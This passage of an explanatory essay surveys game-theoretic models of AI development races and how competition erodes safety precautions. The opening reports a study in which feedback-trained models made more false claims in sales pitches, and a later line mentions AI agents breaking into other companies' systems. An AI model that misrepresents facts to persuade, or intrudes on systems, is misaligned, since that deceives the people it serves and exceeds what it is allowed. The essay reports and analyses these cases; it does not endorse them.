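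Some results also don't fit a simple trade of honesty for popularity. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales by more than half, yet its pitches won almost no extra customers. So some of the added dishonesty may come from retraining a model on its own writing, regardless of which messages the audience prefers. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would help separate the effect of retraining from the effect of audience preference.

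El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches from Llama, one written before training with text feedback and one after. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent. The training made the pitches more persuasive, but the test did not measure whether false claims were the reason.

No companies competed in this experiment. During training, each model's messages competed only with its own alternatives, and the researchers kept the winners. Nobody chose to deceive. A company that trained a model on sales or clicks could likewise get a less honest model without wanting one. Unlike the models, the company could check for the problem, and it would have a reason to, because American law prohibits deceptive sales practices. El and Zou did not study whether a company that found the problem would accept lower sales to fix it. They also measured honesty in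 short messages, which is very different from the months of testing and security work that AI developers might cut.

### What refusing to race would cost a leader

Liv Boeree, a poker champion and science communicator, brought the Moloch idea to a wider audience in her TED talk *The Dark Side of Competition in AI* (2023). She begins with the beauty filters that influencers use on social media to attract followers. Once everyone uses the filters, they give nobody much of an advantage but still harm young people's body image.

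Boeree argues that AI companies are in the same position as they compete for computing power, money and talent. A chief executive may trust her own team to build powerful AI safely but fear that a less careful team will get there first, so she speeds up. The head of the other company, who may think the same about her, speeds up too. Boeree points out that countries have escaped such traps before by agreeing to protect the ozone layer and reduce nuclear weapons. She thinks regulation may help with AI, but that the companies' leaders have the most influence. She wants them to put the common good ahead of their own success and compete over security and alignment research instead.

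When Boeree shared the talk on the Effective Altruism Forum, a researcher in AI alignment and game theory praised it but questioned this part. The researcher argued that leaders who were willing to stop racing might achieve nothing, because their companies might fire them. The researcher guessed that the most important factor is how much a leader would lose by refusing to race, or perhaps that loss and the leader's willingness together.

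If a board fires a chief executive for slowing down and hires one who speeds up, the first executive's refusal to race hasn't slowed even that one company. A law that slowed every company would make caution less of a competitive disadvantage, and so would customers who paid extra for it. But leaders must also be willing to slow down, and one who sees no danger won't do so even when the company would lose little. Anthropic's postponement suggests that leaders have at least some freedom to slow down. How much is hard to know, partly because an executive who wants to race can always blame the competition. Such an executive could cite Alexander's essay, which describes business practices as set by Moloch, so that "no one else has any choice in the matter."

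### A little concern for others

The blog Nintil replies that people set business practices, and that people aren't completely selfish. It argues that many of Alexander's traps would no longer work if he assumed people were 95 percent selfish instead of 100. In the country of electric shocks, someone could admit over dinner that the rules are absurd. The family would agree, since relatives don't expect to kill each other, and the idea would spread from one group of friends to the next until the system collapsed.

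That works because nobody in that country wants to continue the shocks once the others stop. On the lake, Steve wants to keep polluting even when the others filter. He gains $299 by doing so and costs the others $999 in total. Caring about their losses 5 percent as much as his own won't stop him, because it would take about 30 percent.

Five percent could be enough in the AI race, because a disaster would hurt so many more people. Suppose that in the two-developer example the public would also lose 1,000 units in a disaster, ten times the prize, and that each developer gives other people's gains and losses 5 percent of the weight it gives its own. If B is on the safe path, A still gains 10 by going fast. But B loses 50, and the public loses 400 on average from the 40 percent risk of disaster. Five percent of that 450 is 22.5, which is more than A's gain of 10, so A stays safe.

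If B is going fast, the public faces the same 40 percent risk whatever A does. A gains 30 by going fast too, and B's resulting loss of 30 counts for only 1.5 in A's decision, so A goes fast. A little concern for others has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each developer goes slow only if it trusts the other to do the same. Concern for others can even make things worse if each developer thinks, like Boeree's chief executive, that the world will be safer if it wins.

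Nintil also proposes a contract for the fish farmers that takes effect only if all thousand sign, after which a court fines anyone who switches off a filter. Mike can no longer gain by staying out, because without his signature there is no deal and he earns nothing. He might still demand payment for signing, which a court would have to sort out. Such a contract would be harder to enforce among AI companies, because a court can inspect a filter more easily than it can judge whether a company has done enough safety research, and no court can reliably fine both American and Chinese developers.

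Competitors can also merge, as PayPal and its rival X.com did in 2000. An owner of more than 300 farms on Alexander's lake would run all its filters without a contract, because each filter would cost $300 and save the owner's farms more than that. Each of a few large AI companies would bear more of a shared disaster than each of a thousand small ones, so it has somewhat more reason to be careful.

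### How often competition is that intense

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Moloch Hasn't Won* that the world doesn't look the way Alexander's argument predicts. Many employers pay more than the minimum wage, most countries keep military spending to a reasonable share of their economies, and local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike. Competition destroys everything else of value only when it is perfect, with many sellers of identical products, free entry and prices that just cover costs. Real markets are almost never like that, so companies usually have something to spare. The AI industry has few leading developers and very high entry costs, which should leave them more room for safety than a sweatshop owner has.

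But high costs of entry don't guarantee that companies have money to spare. *Perfect Competition*, the next essay in the same series, describes markets, such as ride-sharing, in which companies lose money for years because each hopes to dominate later. The essay calls this "super-perfect competition", since the companies can't break even and can't easily leave. OpenAI is still years away from making a profit, so in this respect it looks more like a ride-sharing company than a profitable monopoly.

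The essay also warns that expecting ruthless competition can bring it about. An executive who is sure that rivals will force the company to cut its safety work has less reason to build up that work now. If enough executives think this way, their prediction will come true, even if the market would have let companies keep their safety work.

Both critics make an exception for very advanced AI. Nintil sets superintelligence aside as an unsolved problem, and Zvi accepts that his reassurance would fail against artificial general intelligence. His broader case also relies on recovery. According to *Perfect Competition*, societies and companies that sacrifice too much become fragile, collapse and are replaced. That has worked for companies because others survived their failures, but a worldwide disaster caused by AI might leave nobody to rebuild.

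## A single race: how much safety the winner keeps

Competition rarely removes every precaution. In a race to build a dangerous technology, the risk depends on how many precautions the winner still has in place when it finishes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety the winner keeps in a race that happens only once. Many later models of AI races build on its model.

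### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which it can't change, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

For example, a team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.8 scores 0.4 and loses to a less capable team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.6. The risk of disaster is then 70 percent instead of 20 percent.

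Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. When μ is large, capability matters much more than risk-taking. If μ is 10, a team that is well behind can't catch up even by giving up all its safety. If μ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable, and the team that takes the most risk wins.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster, which was also the assumption in the two-developer example.

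The teams choose their safety levels once, at the same time. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach the same result gradually, with each cutting its safety a little in response to the others' cuts.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Every team then faces the same decision and chooses the same safety level s, so each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

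If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its score rises by ε and its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. This increase is smaller when μ is large, because the rivals' scores are more spread out and fewer are just ahead. The team gets s on average if it wins and (1 − e)s if a rival wins. The difference is es, so the cut gains the team (ε/μ) × es.

The cut also makes the team's AI more likely to cause a disaster by ε, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens 1/n of the time. The cost is therefore ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

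*es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)*

If this formula gives a number above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the risk is 25 percent. Each team's average payoff is 0.375, though each would get 0.5 if both chose complete safety.

With five teams, safety falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70 percent. Each extra team makes every other team less likely to be the one whose AI gets built, so each has less reason to worry about its AI's safety. An extra team doesn't change how much a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning.

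### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Suppose next that each team learns its own capability but not its rivals'. In equilibrium, a team with capability x chooses

*s = x/(en − e + 1)*

or complete safety if this is above 1. With two teams and e = 1, safety is half of capability.

To see why, suppose the rival follows this rule. With μ = 1.5, its score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.75. A team that chooses s scores x − s, so it wins with probability (x − s)/0.75 and its average payoff is s(x − s)/0.75. This is highest when s is half of x, so following the rule is the best reply to a rival that follows it.

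A team with a capability of 0.4 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.2, because it has little chance of winning unless it takes risks. The strongest possible team, with a capability of 1.5, chooses 0.75, the same level every team chose when none knew any team's capability. Every team below the maximum capability is therefore less safe when it knows its own capability. The winner's capability is 1 on average, which gives it an average safety level of 0.5 and a 50 percent risk of disaster.

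A strong team has more to lose from cutting safety, because it is more likely to win. But weak teams have cut their safety to catch up, which squeezes all the scores into half the original range, so each small cut now moves a team past more of its possible rivals. For the strongest team, these two effects cancel out, so its advantage doesn't make it more careful.

Finally, suppose that every team knows every team's capability. If the leader's capability is Δ (delta) higher than the runner-up's, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, where s is the leader's. Winning is then worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The leader chooses the highest safety level at which the runner-up doesn't gain by overtaking it:

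*s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so s = Δ/e*

At e = 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to the maximum of 1. A leader that is 1.2 ahead can be completely safe, but one that is 0.1 ahead builds an AI with a 90 percent chance of causing a disaster. Two teams that know they are exactly level give up all their safety.

With μ = 1.5, two teams' capabilities differ by 0.5 on average. The average risk is about 52 percent, slightly above half because any lead beyond 1 adds no further safety. In about three in ten races, the lead is less than 0.25 and the risk is above 75 percent.

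The general formulas for the risk of disaster are:

- Private information: 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.
- Public information: 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is below e. Otherwise, add (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

The table applies them with μ = 1.5.

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
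| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

With five teams and private information, each team's safety is a fifth of its capability. With public information, the risk is higher with five teams than with two because the top two teams are usually closer in capability, with an average gap of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

Halving the enmity lowers the risk in every case and makes public information safer than private information. A runner-up that benefits from the leader's success has less reason to overtake it, so the leader can be twice as safe with the same lead.

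Adding teams can reduce the risk. If skill matters a lot (μ = 10, e = 1) and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. If capabilities are public, going from two teams to five raises the risk from about 10 percent to 22 percent, because the two best teams are closer in capability.

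Today's AI companies know roughly how advanced their rivals are, and the leading American companies are close together. In the model, this is the most dangerous situation when enmity is high. But the model assumes that the slightest advantage decides the race.

### When luck also decides the winner

Real research involves luck, so the team that is slightly ahead doesn't always finish first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model for two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. Each state's score, k, is still its capability minus its safety, but the higher score now only makes winning more likely:

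*chance that state 1 wins = exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))*

The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race. If state 1 is ahead by 0.1, it wins 52 percent of the time at m = 1, 73 percent at m = 10 and 99 percent at m = 50. As m rises without limit, the result approaches that of the original model.

When m is low, cutting safety hardly changes a state's chance of winning, so both states stay safe. As m rises, the risk usually rises too. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this for states with no information or private information, except where the risk is zero. With public information, the risk in their simulations rises sharply, then falls slightly once m is above 20.

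Luck also changes how information affects risk. In simulations with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private information when m is above about 6, and safer when m is below that. With public information, states that are far apart know it and compete less, but states that are close may cut safety drastically to win. The danger from close races shrinks quickly when a small advantage no longer decides the winner. States that don't know even their own capability are still at least as safe as states that do.

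The argument for secrecy therefore depends on how decisive the AI race is, which nobody can measure directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging this by how certain people are about what it takes to succeed. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States then spent heavily on a bomb. It later carried out the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. By this standard, an AI race in which more computing power reliably produces better models is more decisive than one that depends on an unpredictable new idea. States act on what they believe, so exaggerated claims about fast, certain progress could also make them less careful.

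Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the missile race of the 1950s to show the danger of private information. In 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles, compared with its own 40. The example shows how a state can race because it wrongly thinks it is behind. But it is weak evidence for the model, in which each state's information is given and states cannot bluff. Building more missiles is also different from making each one less safe.

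The original model counts only the winner's safety, but a team that loses could cause a disaster while testing its own system. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the loser's precautions count too. In the case with two teams, e = 1, μ = 1.5, no information and no luck, counting both sides' precautions equally raises the risk from 25 percent to 62.5 percent. Each side gets only half the benefit of its own precautions when it wins, so it chooses half as much safety.

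A careless rival also makes a careful state less safe. If one side thinks a disaster would be less harmful, it cuts its safety further, and the other side responds by cutting its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues apply this to a democracy racing an autocracy, assuming that democracies care more about avoiding disasters.

### Dividing money between speed and safety

In these models, a team's capability is a matter of luck, but AI companies buy much of theirs from the same budget that pays for safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. A firm is more likely to get there first if it spends more on speed, while spending on safety delays AGI but makes it less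 likely to end in "doom", the paper's word for an existential catastrophe.

They find that dividing the same industry resources among more firms increases both total spending on speed and the risk of doom once AGI arrives. To see why in a simpler contest, suppose that firms have 120 units of resources between them, each spends half its resources on speed, and a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed.

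With two firms, each has 60 units and spends 30 on speed. If one moves another tenth of its budget from safety to speed, its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to 54.5 percent. With six firms, each has 20 units and spends 10 on speed. If one moves another tenth of its budget to speed, its chance rises from 16.7 percent to 19.4 percent.

The smaller firm gains 2.7 percentage points, about 60 percent of what the larger firm gains. But it wins only a third as often, so its weaker safety is only a third as likely to cause doom. Each firm now has more reason to cut safety, but if they all do, none improves its chance of winning.

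As firms join the race and the risk of doom rises, AGI can become worth less than nothing even to the firm that builds it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the number of firms at which this happens the *critical market size*. Firms keep racing even above this size. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

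For example, suppose AGI brings its builder 100 if it is safe, every firm loses 200 if doom occurs, and the risk of doom is 40 percent. Building AGI is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20 on average, so a firm with no rivals wouldn't do it. Now suppose there are four equal firms. If one leaves and the others continue with the same risk, the firm that left still loses 80 on average. If it stays, it also has a one-in-four chance of a prize worth 60 on average, which reduces its expected loss to 65. Every firm therefore stays, although each would prefer that nobody built AGI.

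*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the race for AGI. It argues that a shared catastrophe cancels out of the rivals' calculations, so they act on their fear of coming second. This argument holds only if a firm can't do much to change the risk. In the example, a firm would do better to leave the race if its departure lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than 7.5 percentage points. A reduction that large is more likely in a race between two firms than between nine.

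In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more money always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical market size. Below it, extra money can lower the risk because firms can afford more safety as well as more speed. Above it, competition shifts spending toward speed and the risk rises. Limits on computing power could therefore raise the risk when there are only a few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

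It is hard to tell which side of the critical size the AI industry is on, because that depends on how likely doom is and how bad it would be, and AI companies disagree about both. A government that misjudged this could make the race more dangerous by giving companies money or by taking it away.

The model also implies ways to slow the race without changing anyone's budget. If one firm can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. A public project that puts safety first could have a similar effect on private firms, and might build a safer AGI itself.

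New companies usually bring their own chips and investors, so they add resources instead of dividing a fixed pool. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that each keep their own computing power as others join. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two labs to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that every lab always spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety.

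That calculation also assumes that an extra lab adds no danger unless the labs change their speed. In another version, each lab adds its own danger. Labs may then slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs. So the warning about crowded races doesn't depend on assuming a fixed pool of resources, although adding labs doesn't always make each one race harder.

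### Cheaper computing power

Governments and cloud companies can affect the race through the price of computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance determines each developer's chance of winning:

*performance: p = B × (computing power for performance)^β*

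*safety: s = A × (computing power for safety)^α × p^(−θ)*

The variable s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance. A and B measure how productive a developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly the results improve with more computing power. The number θ (theta) measures the safety tax. When it is high, a more powerful system is much harder to make safe.

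If all developers are the same, cheaper computing power makes the race safer when θ is less than α/β and more dangerous when θ is greater. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, the odds of safety start at 4 to 1 (80 percent), and lower prices lead a developer to use four times as much computing power for both safety and capabilities. At θ = 0.5, the odds improve to about 5.7 to 1, or 85 percent. At θ = 2, they fall to 2 to 1, or 67 percent, because the stronger system needs more than four times as much computing power for safety to stay as safe as before.

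Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy for a single developer can bring the risk as close to zero as one likes, because rivals can no longer compete and the favored developer can concentrate on safety. Smaller subsidies can increase the risk by improving that developer's performance without ending the race.

When the safety tax is high, subsidizing the developer that is better at improving performance can be safer than subsidizing the one behind. A larger lead puts the leader under less pressure, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. In simulations where one developer was twice as productive and the subsidy halved the recipient's price, subsidizing the stronger developer was the safest option at moderately high values of θ. At still higher values, subsidizing neither was safer.

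In the model, a government should help the more careful developer when the developers disagree strongly about how hard safety is to achieve and only the winner can cause a disaster. This is because a developer that thinks safety is easy will spend too little on it. But if the developers disagree only slightly, helping the more careful one often makes the race less safe.

The result can also reverse if the careful developer is careful because it thinks a disaster would be worse. Subsidizing that developer pushes its less worried rival to cut safety to keep up. If the less worried developer gets the subsidy instead, its advantage gives it less reason to cut safety, and the careful developer doesn't cut its own safety as much to catch up. Helping the less worried developer was therefore the safer choice under many of the conditions Jensen and colleagues tested.

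Those findings come from computer calculations at selected values, mostly with two developers, not general proofs. They also concern cheaper computing power that a developer can use however it likes. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying discounts for developers that commit to a certain level of safety. Such discounts would avoid subsidizing extra speed, but someone would have to check that developers kept their commitments.

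### If the prize is shared or developers can choose again

Developers that share the prize have less reason to cut safety. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and each promises to give the loser a third of the prize. The loser then gets half as much as the winner, which has the same effect as lowering the enmity to 0.5. In the table, that lowers the risk from 25 percent to zero with no information, and from 52 percent to 30 percent with public information. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* studies such a promise in a race model and finds conditions under which firms would choose to join and the winner would be completely safe. The promise can work without secrecy, because firms often have more reason to join when they learn more about their rivals.

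The danger doesn't depend on a strict winner-take-all prize either. In Gan's main scenario, a one-year lead over two equal rivals gives a lab only a 55 percent chance of winning the commercial prize, yet the probability of catastrophe is still 75 percent. That probability falls to 49 percent if arriving early matters half as much, and to 12 percent if arriving early doesn't help at all.

Gan set the importance of arriving early to make the labs race at a speed fixed in advance, so these results can't show how strong the real contest is. The contest's estimated importance also depends on the order in which the changes are calculated. Full coordination would lower the probability of catastrophe to 6 percent. Removing the contest for the prize accounts for 91 percent of that improvement if it is done first, but only 39 percent if it is done after each lab counts all the danger it creates.

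The claim that a developer with a large lead will be safe depends more heavily on the kind of prize. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Jensen and colleagues, a more powerful system doesn't win a larger prize, so a developer whose rivals can't catch up gains nothing from more performance. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their result for large subsidies wouldn't strictly hold if developers valued getting advanced AI sooner even without competition. AI companies do value speed, because better models bring in more customers. A subsidy that removed a company's rivals might therefore leave it with a strong reason to hurry.

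The argument for keeping capabilities secret is the most likely to change if developers can choose more than once. In a single race, a team that learns it is level with its rival can only cut safety or risk losing. If the teams can revise their choices, each can slow down on the condition that the other does, but only if it can see what the other is doing. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information can make both sides better off in this way. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust teams may need to agree to stop racing.

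## A race in rounds: when the faster path takes over

A developer that can revise its choices can respond to its rival, but in some races it responds too late to matter. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of W steps in which two developers choose in every round whether to work safely. A safe developer completes one step per round and an unsafe one completes s steps, where s is greater than 1, so the safe path takes W rounds and the unsafe path W/s. If W is 100 and s is 1.5, the safe path takes 100 rounds and the unsafe path about 67, the same ratio as the 15 and 10 months in the two-developer example.

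### Prizes, setbacks and copying

The first developer to finish wins a prize, B, and developers that finish together split it. In each round the market also pays a smaller benefit, b, which the two developers share in proportion to their speed. Working safely costs c per round. Han and colleagues mostly use B = 10,000, b = 4 and c = 1.

An unsafe developer runs two risks. The first is a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of this is p if the developer is unsafe in every round and p/2 if it is unsafe in half of them. The second risk is that, in any round, others find out it is cutting corners, in which case it earns nothing from the market in that round.

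*Always safe* and *always unsafe* developers never change their behavior. A *conditionally safe* developer starts safely, then copies what its rival did in the previous round.

The model uses *evolutionary game theory* to find out which type takes over. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the theory in 1973 to study contests between animals (Han 2023, *Evolutionary game theory*). The developers race each other in pairs, compare earnings and tend to copy whoever earned more rather than calculate their best reply, so successful strategies spread. Han and colleagues use a population of 100 developers. At their usual settings, a developer that sees another earning 10 more per round copies it with a probability of 73 percent.

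### When the finish is near

The finish counts as near when the prize, spread over the rounds of the race, is much larger than the income per round. With W = 100, the prize is worth 100 per round of a safe race, while the income b is only 4. The market income and the cost of safety then hardly matter, and each developer earns roughly the following per round.

| Developer and rival | Formula | p = 0.2 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
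|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Safe against unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe against safe | 150 × (1 − p) | 120 | 60 | 15 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | 75 × (1 − p) | 60 | 30 | 7.5 |

The 150 is the whole prize divided by 67 rounds. At p = 0.6, the four payoffs are the same as in the two-developer example, where the risk was only 40 percent. The risk has to be higher here because this model measures earnings per round, so finishing early raises a developer's payoff.

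Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when 50 is more than 75 × (1 − p), which means a risk above 33 percent. In general, safety is better for all when

*p > 1 − 1/s*

For safety to spread, safe developers must also hold their own against unsafe ones. Suppose half the population is safe. A safe developer then earns 50 in half its races and nothing in the others, an average of 25. An unsafe developer averages 112.5 × (1 − p), halfway between its two payoffs. Safety comes out ahead only if the risk is above 78 percent, or in general when

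*p > 1 − 1/(3s)*

In a large population, this comparison also shows which takeover is more likely, one safe newcomer converting an unsafe population or the reverse.

Han and colleagues divide risk levels into three zones. The *compliance zone* is above 78 percent, where unsafe work is so dangerous that developers give it up without any rules. The *dilemma zone* is between 33 and 78 percent, where developers would all earn more by being safe, but copying leads them to work unsafely. The *innovation zone* is below 33 percent, where unsafe work spreads and earns more for everyone. At a risk of 20 percent, a rule that forced both developers to be safe would cut their earnings from 60 to 50 each.

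A larger speed advantage raises both boundaries.

| Speed advantage, s | Safety is better for all above | Safety spreads above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 78% |
| 2 | 50% | 83% |
| 3 | 67% | 89% |

The dilemma zone is widest when cutting corners saves very little time. Even a 10 percent speed advantage is enough to win the whole prize from a safe rival, but if both developers cut corners, they gain little from finishing sooner.

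Adding developers also widens the dilemma zone. With five in each race and s = 1.5, above 33 percent safety is still better for everyone, but it spreads only above 94 percent. One unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

Adding conditionally safe developers doesn't change these results, which is surprising because strategies of this kind often sustain cooperation in repeated games. A conditionally safe developer facing an unsafe one falls half a step behind in the first round. It then matches its rival's speed, so it stays half a step behind and wins nothing.

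That depends on a strict rule about who wins. Counted in whole rounds, both developers would reach step 100 in round 67. If they split the prize, conditional safety would spread at any risk above 33 percent and the dilemma would disappear. Luck could have a similar effect, since a developer half a step behind would win nearly half the time. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which builds on this model, adds a developer that starts unsafe and then copies its rival, so it never loses that half step.

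### Who benefits from cutting corners

The innovation zone exists only because the model rewards finishing early so heavily. If the prize were worth the same whenever it came, two unsafe developers would gain nothing by finishing in two-thirds of the time. Safe development would then be better for everyone at any risk above zero, and it would spread once the risk exceeded 67 percent. Measuring earnings per round makes sense for companies that finish one product and start on the next, but it makes less sense for a race to a single system that changes the world, unless having that system a third sooner makes it worth 50 percent more.

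The model also counts only the developers' earnings as social welfare. At a risk of 20 percent, two unsafe developers together earn 120 per round, while two safe ones earn 100. But suppose a single setback hits both unsafe developers and harms the public. If that harm exceeds two-thirds of the prize, the safe race is better overall.

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) justify treating setbacks as mainly private by arguing that the risk from AI falls more on individual developers or users, unlike the danger from climate change, which everyone shares. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this kind of research, draws the same contrast. This argument fits a faulty product that ruins its maker's reputation. It is a worse fit for OpenAI's agents breaking into other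 companies' systems, and it does not fit the danger in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which threatens every firm.

Han and colleagues checked what happens if an unsafe developer's setback also takes away some or all of its rival's earnings. When the finish is near, neither threshold changes. This result offers limited reassurance, because a safe developer that loses the race has almost no earnings to lose. The check also leaves out harm to the public and the possibility that a disaster ends the race for the other developers in the population.

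### When the finish is far off

If the race takes a million rounds, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so developers care about what they earn during the race. Two safe developers each earn 1 per round, which is half of b, minus the cost of safety. Two unsafe developers each earn 2 × (1 − p) if nobody catches them, so safety is better for all only when the risk p is above 50 percent. The speed advantage no longer affects this threshold, because two equally fast developers split the market evenly at any speed.

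Conditionally safe developers now do well because they lose almost nothing by being half a step behind. They spread against unsafe developers at any risk above 25 percent. Between 25 and 50 percent, the dilemma is therefore reversed, and developers work safely although they would earn more by taking risks. At a risk of 40 percent, two unsafe developers would earn 1.2 each, compared with 1 each for two safe developers. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in this zone.

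That conclusion rests on an odd feature of the formulas, which apply the risk of a setback only to the winner. A conditionally safe developer facing an unsafe one cuts corners in every round but the first, yet it finishes just behind, so the risk doesn't reduce its earnings. The check with shared setbacks removes this advantage. If the rival loses half its earnings in a setback, conditional safety spreads only above 33 percent, and if it loses everything, only above 50 percent. Developers then take more risks, and the reversed dilemma shrinks until it disappears. So who suffers the setback affects the result for a distant finish, but not for a near one.

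Detection also matters much more in a long race. Suppose others find out about unsafe work in half of all rounds. An unsafe developer's income against a safe rival then falls from 2.4 to 1.2 per round, while the rival's rises from 0.6 to 1.8, because the rival gets the whole market whenever the unsafe developer is caught. Developers that always work safely then spread whatever the risk of a setback. In the short race, the same detection rate lowers an unsafe developer's income by 1.2 out of more than 150, and even a developer caught in every round still collects the prize.

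Longer penalties make no difference in the short race either. Han and colleagues made a developer that was caught lose its market income for many more rounds. This had an effect only in the long race, where it was the same as catching the developer every time.

A penalty that took away the prize itself would work in both cases. For example, at p = 0.4 and s = 1.5, if a regulator had a 63 percent chance of catching an unsafe winner and barring it from the prize, the winner's expected gain would fall enough for safety to spread. The regulator would have to act before the winner became too powerful to stop.

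Developers act on how close they think the finish is, so believing it is near could weaken ordinary monitoring even if they are wrong. The journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, likewise warns that believing in a race can create one.

### Sanctions, rewards and pledges

Developers can also put pressure on each other. In the 2020 study of incentives, Han and colleagues let safe developers slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, but doing so also slowed the safe developers. When the finish is near, these sanctions reduce unsafe work in the dilemma zone, especially if the safe developer loses little speed by imposing them. Even sanctions that stop both developers completely make safety spread throughout the dilemma zone, because an unsafe developer can no longer win anything from a safe one that punishes it.

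In the innovation zone, however, sanctions that are effective and easy to impose also suppress unsafe work, which lowers everyone's earnings. Rewards avoid this loss, and a safe developer might offer them by sharing knowledge or staff to speed up other safe developers. But safe developers that accept help without giving any do even better, so helpers remain rare. In the dilemma zone, rewards usually work less well than sanctions. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows the risk and sanctions when it is clearly high.

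The case for caution about sanctions is weaker if failing to enforce safety when it is needed does more harm than enforcing it when it is not. With s = 1.5, forcing two developers to be safe when the risk is 20 percent lowers each one's payoff by 10 per round. Failing to force them when the risk is 60 percent lowers it by 20, not counting any harm to the public.

A regulator may not know which zone the race is in. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes a voluntary but binding pledge to work safely. The pledge takes effect only if both developers sign, and only signers who break it face sanctions. In the dilemma zone, the most successful signers work safely with other signers, punish those who break the pledge, and work unsafely against anyone who refuses to sign.

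At a risk of 60 percent, two such signers earn 50 each. A developer that refuses to sign could have won 60 from a rival that always plays safe, but here it gets only 30 because its rival goes fast too, so signing is attractive. In the innovation zone, however, two developers that refuse earn more than two that sign, and no one punishes them for refusing.

The pledge works because each developer knows before the first round whether its rival has promised to be safe, so it never falls the half step behind that made conditional safety fail. But someone still has to notice when a signer cheats. If punishing cheats sets the punishing developer back a lot, some cheating persists. Having an outside institution punish cheats instead gives similar results.

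### Unequal developers and other assumptions

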